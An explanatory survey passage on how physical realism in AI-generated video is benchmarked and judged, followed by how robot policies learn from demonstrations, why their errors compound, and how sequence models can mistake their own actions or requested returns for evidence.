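Wan 2.2, an open model, ranks differently from test to test. Its larger version has the highest score in *Principia* and ties for first with Veo 3.1 in *PhyGround*, but ranks fifth of eight in Gao and colleagues' test. In *Physion-Eval*, Wan 2.2 has the second-highest glitch rate for third-person clips (90.3%) and the lowest for first-person clips (83.5%).

These results can all be correct. *Physion-Eval* counts a flickering block as a glitch, but the flicker does not affect the *Principia* score if the block reaches the bottom of the ramp at the right time. The tests also differ in what they do when the requested event never happens. Pothiraj and colleagues handle this case by arranging their questions in a graph. The evaluator first checks whether there is a ball, then whether it falls, and only then whether it falls realistically. If the answer to one question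 is no, every question that depends on it also gets a no. Unlike a single total, the separate scores for objects, actions and physics show where the clip first went wrong.

Other tests compare a generated clip with a recording. Physics-IQ, an older benchmark, gives a generator the start of a real scene and measures how closely the movement in its continuation overlaps with the movement in the recording. Lin and colleagues object that this assumes only one correct continuation. A pencil balanced on its tip, for example, may fall to the left or to the right. If the recording shows it falling to the left, a physically correct fall to the right gets a low score. A ball that falls slightly too slowly can also overlap well with the recording, even though its acceleration is wrong. Comparing a clip with a recording is a reasonable test of prediction only when the starting conditions determine the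 outcome.

Human judgement varies too. Gao and colleagues asked people to rate clips of the same task, then compared how the ratings ordered 917 pairs of clips. Two people's ratings agreed on which clip was better, or that they were equal, in only 56.6% of pairs. The automatic measurements agreed with one person's ratings in 51.6%. One person's verdict on one clip is therefore weak evidence, but a large panel can rank generators reliably. When Lin and colleagues split their raters into two random halves, the two rankings of the generators had a correlation of about 0.93.

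### Can an AI model judge the physics?

Panels of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a vision-language model whether a clip looks right. There is strong evidence against relying on these judges. In *Physion-Eval*, the best of ten AI judges scored a $J$ of 19.1 points on third-person clips and 9.8 on first-person ones, well below the scores of untrained people. Most of the judges called nearly every clip realistic, and giving them more frames or more time to reason hardly helped. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to explain what was wrong with the melting ice that grew, it described a faulty shadow that wasn't there.

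Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave four judges both lawful clips and simulated clips made to break one physical relation. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 54.5% of the time. Pothiraj and colleagues found a similar result for GPT-5.5, which answered about 65% of their physics questions correctly. Gao and colleagues, citing that work, report that it answered 88.4% of questions about objects correctly. These models are evidently much better at recognising what is in a clip than at checking how it moves.

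Chen and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with measured quantities for the same physical properties. The judge gave full marks 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measured quantities. The 0.84 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used human ratings to check which settings for their measuring tools worked best, but the gap is large.

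AI judges are sometimes too harsh. In *PhyGround*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fluid scenes an average score of 1.86, while people gave them 3.57. Gemini's average rose to 3.29 when its prompt included a checklist of things to look for, so the wording of a judge's prompt can change how good a generator appears. In one clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, but Gemini gave it 1 on the grounds that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way.

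Lin and colleagues trained a smaller judge, PhyJudge-9B, on their human ratings. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors on individual clips can cancel out in these averages, and all the test clips came from one generator, Veo 3.1. The general-purpose judges in these studies all have successors that may do better, but scores from any of them need to be checked against human ratings or measurements before use.

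### Have newer generators improved?

The strongest evidence comes from tests that give older and newer generators the same tasks. In Gao and colleagues' test, the two highest scorers were Seedance 2.5 (57.76) and MiniMax H3 (54.89), both released in 2026. Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, both from 2025, scored 35.66 and 31.97. On a task where two hanging spheres with the same charge should push each other apart, the two leaders scored above 97, and the other six generators scored 15 or less. Seedance 2.5 also had the highest scores for mechanics in *PVBench*, both with and without a first image.

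Progress is uneven, however. LingBot-Video, also from 2026, scored 32.25 in Gao and colleagues' test, below Wan 2.2. On free fall, Seedance 2.5 scored 29.50, lower than Cosmos 3 Super and LingBot-Video. In *PVBench*, Wan 2.2 followed text prompts better than Wan 2.1 (73.1 against 64.8) but scored lower in three of the four areas of physics.

Larger models don't consistently do better either. In *Principia*, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 scored 0.419, about twice the 5-billion version's 0.205. But making Cosmos 2.5 seven times as large raised its score only from 0.148 to 0.199 and made its bouncing balls less accurate. The makers of the two leading models may have changed the data, design and size at once, so their results don't show which change helped.

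### Four proposed causes

These tests are run on finished generators, so they show errors but don't isolate the causes. Zhang and colleagues suspect the training objective, which rewards a model for reconstructing a clip's appearance and has no separate term for physical laws. A rough calculation shows why this could matter. In the video model described earlier, one latent frame has 80 by 45 positions, or 3,600. A small ball might cover four of them, about 0.1% of the frame. If every position counts equally, a slightly misplaced ball adds little to the training error compared with a poorly reconstructed background.

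A model that perfectly matched the distribution of real footage would obey physical laws, because real footage does. The training objective affects which errors remain when data and computing power are limited. Some training videos also misrepresent physics because people have edited them. Zhang and colleagues found quality problems in about a quarter of WISA-80K, a collection of clips sorted by physical phenomenon. Some clips had cuts between shots, some were animations, and some ran backwards, so that water turned back into ice. The researchers removed such clips from their test, but a large training set collected from the internet probably contains many like them.

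A second cause is that frames don't show everything that determines what happens next. A photograph of a block on a ramp doesn't show the block's mass, the friction beneath it or whether it is already moving. The generator has to fill in these values, and different values lead to different physically possible outcomes. If it doesn't use one set of values throughout, the motion may blend several of those outcomes.

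Hidden quantities can't explain most of the failures in *Principia*, however, because its relations largely avoid them. A block on a ramp at angle $\theta$, with friction coefficient $\mu$, accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta).$$

Mass does not appear in this formula, so a heavy block and a light one of the same material should arrive together. Pendulums are an even clearer case because their lengths are visible, and one four times as long should take twice as long to swing. Yet in clips from Veo 3.1 and the larger Cosmos model, pendulums of different lengths took nearly the same time to swing. Each pendulum may look right on its own, but the two together are physically impossible. This resembles the error in a generated hand that has the wrong number of fingers, though each finger is drawn correctly. It is not known whether the two errors have the same cause.

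The third proposal is that generators copy what usually happens in similar-looking training clips and do not learn a rule. Two tasks in Gao and colleagues' test are suggestive here. When floating ice melts in fresh water, the water level stays the same. But if the ice contains a stone, the stone sinks once the ice has melted. With stone mass $m$, stone density $\rho_s$ and water density $\rho_w$, the volume below the surface changes by

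$$\Delta V = m\left(\frac{1}{\rho_s} - \frac{1}{\rho_w}\right),$$

which is negative because stone is denser than water, so the level falls. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.61 with plain ice and 15.00 with the stone, and all 15 points came from visual consistency. A generator that simply kept the water level still would produce this pattern. But the clips could also have failed for another reason, for example if the stone never sank, so this is only a hint.

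A researcher could test directly whether video models learn physical rules or copy similar cases by controlling the training data. They could train a small model on simulated balls moving at certain speeds, leaving out a middle band and all speeds above a limit, and then have it continue clips at each speed. A model that had learned the rule would keep every ball's speed constant, while one that copied would do well at the trained speeds but let other balls drift towards those speeds. Lu and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits used this design for still pictures, and their models almost never produced a valid new sum. This makes copying plausible for video too, but motion may be easier to learn because it changes smoothly with speed, whereas a sum is an arbitrary rule.

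The fourth cause, accumulation, applies when a program builds a long video from short pieces. If it passes only the last frame of each piece to the next, a ball in mid-air may reverse direction, because a single frame doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Passing on several frames solves this but doesn't stop errors from building up. If each piece changes the water level in a glass by about 2% in a random direction, the typical change after 25 pieces is $\sqrt{25} \times 2\% = 10\%$. If the changes all go the same way, it is about 50%. Nothing prompts the generator to correct the level, because a glass with the wrong amount of water looks just as realistic as one with the right amount. Most clips in these tests last ten seconds or less, so their scores are weak evidence of how far a video of several minutes would drift.

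## How does a sequence model predict actions, and why do its errors grow?

A model that extends a video using frames it has already generated can drift away from realistic footage. Robot policies have a similar problem, because each action changes what the camera records next. Once a policy strays from its training examples, it has to choose its next action from an unfamiliar position. How fast the errors grow depends on the form of the actions, the training data and the physical system being controlled.

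### How recorded behaviour becomes training data

To record a demonstration, a person often steers the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera image and the command at each step. One attempt at a task becomes a sequence of observations and actions:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

*Behaviour cloning* turns such sequences into an ordinary supervised learning problem, in which the model receives an observation and learns to reproduce the expert's action. For continuous actions, such as joint positions, the simplest objective is the average squared error. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write it as

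$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2.$$

For discrete actions, such as pressing a button on a game controller, the model learns to give the recorded action a high probability, as a language model does with the next token.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is often easy to demonstrate a grasp but hard to write a formula that rewards good ones. But demonstrations cover only the states the expert reached. If every demonstrator brings the gripper straight to the blue mug, the data contain no example of what to do when the gripper is five centimetres to the left of the mug.

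### Predicting actions from a desired result

Plain behaviour cloning copies poor attempts as faithfully as good ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, address this by telling the model how well each recorded attempt went. They add the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Each step of a recording supplies three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The model, a transformer of the kind used for text, receives the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. For most Atari games, the researchers used 30 steps, or 90 tokens. The model predicts the next action from the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier in this window. The training loss covers only the actions, because predicting states or returns as well did not improve the results.

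To use the model, a person chooses a target, for example 10 points. The model outputs an action, and the game returns a new state and perhaps 3 points. The program then lowers the target to 7, adds the new state to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next action.

The return-to-go helped most when the recordings varied in quality. One data set came from the practice runs of a simulated hopping robot. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Decision Transformer scored 82.7 on it and plain cloning 27.6. On data from a single mediocre policy the two were close, at 67.6 and 63.9. With plentiful data, cloning only the best part of the recordings often worked about as well, which suggests that a high target mainly leads the model to imitate the better attempts. (Some of those attempts may owe their high return to luck.)

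### Writing actions as tokens

A vision-language-action model usually receives an instruction such as "lift the mug" instead of a target return. It is built on a pretrained vision-language model that already outputs tokens, so the most direct way to turn that model into a policy is to write the robot's commands as tokens.

Suppose a robot command consists of seven numbers, one of which sets how far the gripper moves sideways, up to 5 centimetres in either direction. A program divides this 10-centimetre range into 256 bins, each about 0.4 millimetres wide, and uses the bin's index as a token. The model then trains on these tokens as it would on text. Rounding to the middle of a bin causes an error of up to 0.2 millimetres, which is harmless for most grasps.

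Speed is a bigger difficulty, because the model generates tokens one after another and a run of 16 commands would need 112 of them. According to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a method called FAST compresses action sequences so that the model needs fewer decoding steps.

### Producing a chunk of actions from noise

Many recent policies instead use diffusion or flow matching to produce an *action chunk*, a short run of future commands. The procedure is the same as for generating a picture, except that the output is a table of numbers. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes policies with up to 552 billion parameters, in which the network that produces the chunk also receives the robot's state and features computed from the image and the instruction.

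The usual argument for this design is that people solve the same task in different ways, which a regression policy would average, while a generative policy can pick one. Pan and colleagues tested this argument on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both kinds of policy. Flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that needed high precision, such as hanging up a tool. They then replaced each action sampled from a flow policy with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned several ways to act, averaging them should have ruined its performance, but success on three tasks fell by only two to four percentage points.

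They attribute the advantage on precise tasks to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal, and to the noise added in training. That seems right for most of these benchmarks, though variety among the demonstrators may still matter. In one comparison, flow policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 78% of attempts, and regression policies trained on them succeeded in 58%. When the demonstrations came from a policy with no randomness, the figures were 72% and 64%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8.

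### One cycle on a robot

*TraceFlow* (2026), a method for steering such policies, describes how they run. For the blue mug, one cycle would go as follows:

1. The cameras photograph the table. The policy receives the image, the instruction and the current readings from the robot's joints or gripper.
2. The vision-language model, often called the *backbone*, turns these inputs into a set of features.
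3. A smaller network, the *action expert*, starts with a chunk of random numbers and moves it towards a plausible movement in several steps. *ScaleVLA* uses four steps and, on a standard set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, chunks of 16 commands. The backbone runs only once per chunk, because all four steps reuse its features.
4. A program converts the numbers from the scale used in training to real units.
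5. The robot carries out the commands in order. If they specify positions, a fast low-level controller works out how to drive the motors to reach each one.
6. The cameras take a new picture, and the cycle begins again.

Some systems predict new chunks before the old ones have finished and average the overlapping commands. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), this reduces jitter.

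### Robot policies of 2025 and 2026

Much current research builds on $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, two VLA models from Physical Intelligence. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* credits $\pi_0$ with introducing the flow-matching action expert, and $\pi_{0.5}$ with working better in new surroundings after training on more varied data. *PAMAE* (2026), which proposes a different design for the action expert, lists token-by-token, chunked, diffusion and flow-matching generation as the usual options. Developers choose among them based on how complex and smooth the movements must be and how often the robot needs new commands.

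Some systems combine tokens and flow matching. Wall-OSS-0.5 (X Square Robot, 2026) uses action tokens to help train its backbone and flow matching to produce the robot's movements. In the company's own tests without task-specific fine-tuning, the model's average progress score was 50.0 on tasks seen in training and 53.6 on new ones, though it scored above 80 on several tasks.

For other new systems, company claims are the main evidence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA model, can control machines from tabletop arms to full humanoids, with a second model above it to reason about the scene. Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip adds actions to a four-billion-parameter vision-language model and learned from over 38,000 hours of data, according to Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*. Qazinform's *Nvidia announces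 open AI models for autonomous driving* describes Alpamayo R1, a VLA model that drives cars. Dyna Robotics (2026) calls its DYNA-2 a "world-action model" because it learns to predict the next video frame as well as the next action. Dyna pretrained it on over a million hours of first-person video of people and no robot data.

### How one mistake leads to the next

All these policies can suffer from *compounding error*. If a policy moves the gripper slightly too far left, the next camera image differs a little from those in the demonstrations. The next command is then more likely to be wrong, and the image after that will probably differ even more.

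Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Let $J$ be the total cost of a task with $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

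where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square appears because a first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps that remain, which on average is about half of them. Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T/2$ gives $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so the bound has the right order of magnitude.

Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

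$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula fits, for instance, a model that should keep repeating one of two symbols. It copies its own last output but flips it by accident with probability $\varepsilon$. After a flip, all later outputs are wrong until a second accident reverses the first. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the numbers are:

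| Steps | Mistakes if each step were independent | Mistakes in this example | Upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 160 |

In the worst case, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. At 1,000 steps, the upper bound is 1,000 mistakes, or one per step, so it guarantees nothing.

### Asking the expert for corrections

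Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learned policy reaches. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy visits, adds the answers to the data and trains again. After several rounds, the data set contains examples of the gripper to the left of the mug and the right way to bring it back.

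If a policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 5$, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the older bound. The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If the robot knocks the mug off the table, even the expert can't recover, and $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left.

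DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues note can be expensive or impossible. Training a real robot this way means running an unfinished policy, whose mistakes could damage the equipment. Ross and colleagues tested the algorithm on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no physical damage.

### Is quadratic growth inevitable?

Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can do better without corrections if it minimises the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner uses one network for all steps that could represent the expert exactly. Leaving out constants, the extra cost is then at most

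$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner can choose from and $R$ the largest possible total cost. If only final success or failure counts, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task drops out of the bound. If every step can cost up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

This is because the log loss limits the share of runs in which the policy ever departs from the expert. If it departs in 1% of runs, the average shortfall in performance can't exceed 1% of $R$, however early the departures come. When the expert's choices are random, quadratic growth can return in the worst case. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall from imperfect imitation did not grow with the length of the task.

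These guarantees count any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. That makes sense for words or button presses, but it also counts a motor command that is off by a hundredth of a millimetre. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's average numerical error can be arbitrarily close to zero while it almost never matches a continuous action exactly. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, which makes the polynomial bounds uninformative.

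### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues go on to show that errors can grow exponentially in systems that look easy to control. Their main result makes four assumptions:

- The physical system is stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly.
- The expert is deterministic, and the expert's actions change smoothly with the state.
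- The learning algorithm receives only demonstrations. It has no equations for the system and cannot try anything out.
- The learned policy is *simple*. It responds smoothly to the current state and ignores earlier ones, and any random noise in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

Under these conditions, there are imitation problems in which the error during execution is at least

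$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the scale of imitation error that the best algorithms achieve on the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. $L$ and $M$ limit how quickly and how abruptly the policy's response can change, and $C$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result applies to behaviour cloning and any other method that learns only from recorded data, because it depends on the form of the policy, not on how the algorithm finds it.

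A one-dimensional example from the same work shows the main idea. Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance from the correct path, in millimetres, and let

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's correction. We can set $\rho = 1.2$. The sign $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner has no way of finding out which. In every demonstration the robot stays exactly on the path, so $x$ and $u$ are always zero and the data contain no information about $\xi$. Close to the path, any smooth policy behaves roughly like $u = kx$, which gives

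$$x_{t+1} = (\xi\rho + k)\,x_t.$$

If $k = 0$, an error of 1 millimetre grows by 20% at each step and reaches about 1.5 metres after 40 steps. If $k = -1.2$, the error disappears at once when $\xi = +1$, but when $\xi = -1$ the correction increases the error, which reaches 1.1 metres after eight steps. For any value of $k$, the error grows for at least one of these two values of $\xi$.

This system is unstable even without a policy, which makes its failure less surprising. For a stable system the researchers need two dimensions, $x$ and $y$, and two candidate systems, A and B. With one choice of their numbers, the next value of $x$ is

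$$\text{A: } 1.5x + 0.75y + u, \qquad \text{B: } -0.875x + 0.75y + u.$$

Without control input, errors die out in both systems. In A, an error of 1 in $x$ first grows to about 1.7, but it also changes $y$, which then pulls $x$ back. In the relevant demonstrations, $x$ stays at zero because the expert cancels the influence of $y$ with $u = -0.75y$. A policy that copies this control correctly also removes the pull from $y$ that made A stable.

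It must therefore correct $x$ as well, with $u = ax - 0.75y$. For errors to shrink, $a$ must lie between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ in A, and between $-0.125$ and $1.875$ in B. These ranges don't overlap, but the demonstrations look the same in both systems. In an experiment with a system of this type, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Even random commands did better than the cloned policy. A low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on a robot.

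If the physical system may be unstable, the error can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the algorithm produces. Ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000.

Both results show that difficult problems exist, but ordinary tasks may not be like them. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Using action tokens does not avoid the problem, because the arm still moves through continuous space even though rounding makes the policy's outputs discrete. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

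### Why chunks and varied demonstrations help

A policy that breaks any one of the theorem's assumptions about it might avoid this error growth. In the one-dimensional example, a policy could alternate between $-1.2x$ and $+1.2x$. One of the two is right, so the error reaches zero within two steps and never exceeds 2.4 millimetres. This policy is not simple in the theorem's sense, because it depends on time as well as the current state.

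Action chunks also violate that assumption. While the robot carries out a chunk, its commands do not respond to the current state, so the policy cannot amplify its own errors through feedback. If the system is stable, disturbances shrink in the meantime. For example, if each new prediction multiplies an error by 3 and the error shrinks by 20% at every step, a policy that makes a new prediction at each step multiplies the error by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ per step. With chunks of eight commands, the factor is $3 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.5$ per chunk, so the error shrinks toward zero.

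*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this argument. If the system is stable and the chunks are long enough, the error of a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the imitation error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the task's length. The guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunk, so it does not hold if the policy predicts 16 commands but predicts again after the first. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

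Stability is a reasonable assumption for many robot arms, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. The assumption does not hold for a system in which errors grow by themselves, like the one-dimensional example, and chunks would not help there.

For unstable systems, the expert data have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple method, *noise injection*. While the expert controls the robot, a program adds small random disturbances to the commands before the robot carries them out, but records the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. In the one-dimensional example, a disturbance of 1 millimetre would be enough, because the expert's response, $-1.2$ or $+1.2$, reveals the sign.

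The researchers keep some demonstrations free of noise because noisy runs drift away from the path the policy should follow. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection and never runs an unfinished policy. With enough noise, it matched more elaborate methods on a simulated running robot. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that if the expert's states are already spread out enough, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth, even in a system that is unstable without control.

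### The price of longer chunks

A policy that doesn't use the current state during a chunk can't respond to changes in the scene until the next chunk. If a robot executes 20 commands per second, a chunk of 16 lasts 0.8 seconds. A mug that starts sliding at 10 centimetres per second just after the camera takes a picture will move 8 centimetres before the next one. Computing each chunk adds to the delay, because a flow policy has to run its action expert several times per chunk.

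A robot can execute only the first part of each chunk and then predict again, which shortens the delay but gives disturbances less time to die out. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that fairly short chunks are enough in a stable system, and that longer ones add little benefit. The best length probably differs between a robot that sorts blocks on an empty table and one that takes a mug from somebody's hand. Even when sorting blocks, a robot that misses a block early in a chunk will carry out the remaining commands, and may already be lifting its empty gripper when the policy receives the next image.

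## Why do action predictors follow the wrong cues?

A new camera image helps a robot only if its policy responds to the right information. A policy learns which actions accompanied which inputs in its training recordings. Some of these links exist only because the demonstrator knew something that nobody recorded, or because someone always set up the scene the same way. These links can stop holding once the policy chooses the actions itself.

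### Treating one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes *self-delusion*, an error in which a sequence model treats its own past actions as evidence about the world. In the paper's example, one closed box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model trains on recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The recordings do not include what the expert knew, so they show only that the opened box always contains the prize.

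Now the model has to choose. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks, say, box 1 at random. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. If the program adds the choice to the sequence as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{P(a=1)} = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{\frac12} = 1.$$

The model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2.

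The formula is correct for the expert's choices, which depend on where the prize is, but not for the model's pick, which is random. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler has been running for ten minutes learns something about the season, because the season affects how long it runs. If the farmer turns it on for ten minutes as an experiment, the farmer can't learn anything about the season from the running time. Researchers call the second case an *intervention* and write it as $\text{do}(a)$.

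Treating the model's pick as an intervention leaves the probabilities for the prize's location unchanged:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = P(\theta=1) = \tfrac12,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

The result of the action still counts as evidence. If a frog jumps out of box 1, the prize must be in box 2.

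The false certainty arises too late to affect a single choice, but it matters when the model has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. A model that imitates this expert doesn't know which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% probability of being the best.

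Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own play as the expert's, the play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six, because the expert would choose it 60% of the time if it were the best and 10% of the time if it were not. The loss divides those odds by three. The odds therefore double, and the probability rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the model treats the play as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to about 8%.

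With the faulty calculation, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds. In one of these runs, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. With the correct calculation, all three runs moved towards the best machine. Three runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

### When does self-delusion disappear?

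The error occurs only when a hidden fact influenced the expert's actions. If the boxes are glass and the prize is visible, the model's choice adds no information about where the prize is, and both calculations give the same answer. The error also shrinks as observations become more informative. If the blue mug is visible on the table, a robot's own movements add little information about where the mug is. The risk is greater if the mug is in one of two closed cupboards and the demonstrator knew which. In the recordings, an arm in front of the left cupboard then always means that the mug is inside, so the arm's position alone could mislead a policy, even one that keeps no record of past actions.

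Language models can make the same mistake because their own words become part of their input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has twice told it that the menu has tacos. They expect the error to be small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear.

One proposed remedy for self-delusion is *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model chooses a box, and then an expert who knows the answer names the right one. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, but the sequence continues from the model's own choice. This resembles DAgger, which also asks an expert for corrections, but the reason for it is different. DAgger matters less as a model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains regardless of the model's size or how many recordings it learns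 from.

The error is much harder to correct with recordings alone. If the model picks box 2 and the recording shows the expert opening box 1, the recording doesn't show what the model would have observed next. A different recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because in that one the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and thought that a solution would need assumptions about what the expert might have known.

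### Asking for a lucky result

The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, can make a related mistake. In its training data, a high return is partly evidence that conditions were favourable. Entering a high target doesn't change the conditions, but the model may then predict actions as if they were favourable. Ortega and colleagues therefore regard choosing a goal as an action too, one that can mislead a model about its situation.

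Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 6 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal odds. The recordings contain 100 attempts at each, so there are 100 returns of 6, 50 of 10 and 50 of 0. The model predicts

$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(R \mid a')\,P(a')}.$$

Every return of 10 came from the gamble, so $P(\text{gamble} \mid R=10) = 1$. A user who asks for a return of 10 always gets the gamble, which returns 5 on average, less than the safe action. More data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly what an agent that earned 10 had probably done, while the user wants to know which action has the highest average return.

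In this case, asking for 6 would work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example where no target works. One action always earns 1. One of two gambles also earns 1 half the time, but loses 2.5 on average. If the recordings contain this gamble and the safe action equally often, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 came from the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\frac13 \times (-2.5) + \frac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17$.

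They also prove when conditioning on a goal is safe. If $z$ is the goal, a model with unlimited data reaches it consistently only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Selecting the recordings that reached the goal must not change how the environment appears to respond to actions. Selecting for a return of 10 breaks this condition, because the gamble always wins in the selected recordings.

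Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of similar attempts. A network first sorts the attempts into groups. Its training favours groups that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, so that lucky and unlucky attempts at the same behaviour end up together. ESPER then trains the policy on each group's average return. In the 6-or-10 example, the gambles would all be labelled 5 and the safe attempts 6, so the highest available target would select the safe action.

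Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks that involve chance. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates each action's expected return. The best possible score is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

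They created these tasks because most tests of such methods used environments with little or no randomness, where repeating a successful sequence of actions nearly always succeeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) proved that return conditioning finds the best policy only under strong assumptions: the environment is almost deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. Good scores in robot simulators and Atari games are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would work in driving or conversation, where other people's behaviour adds randomness.

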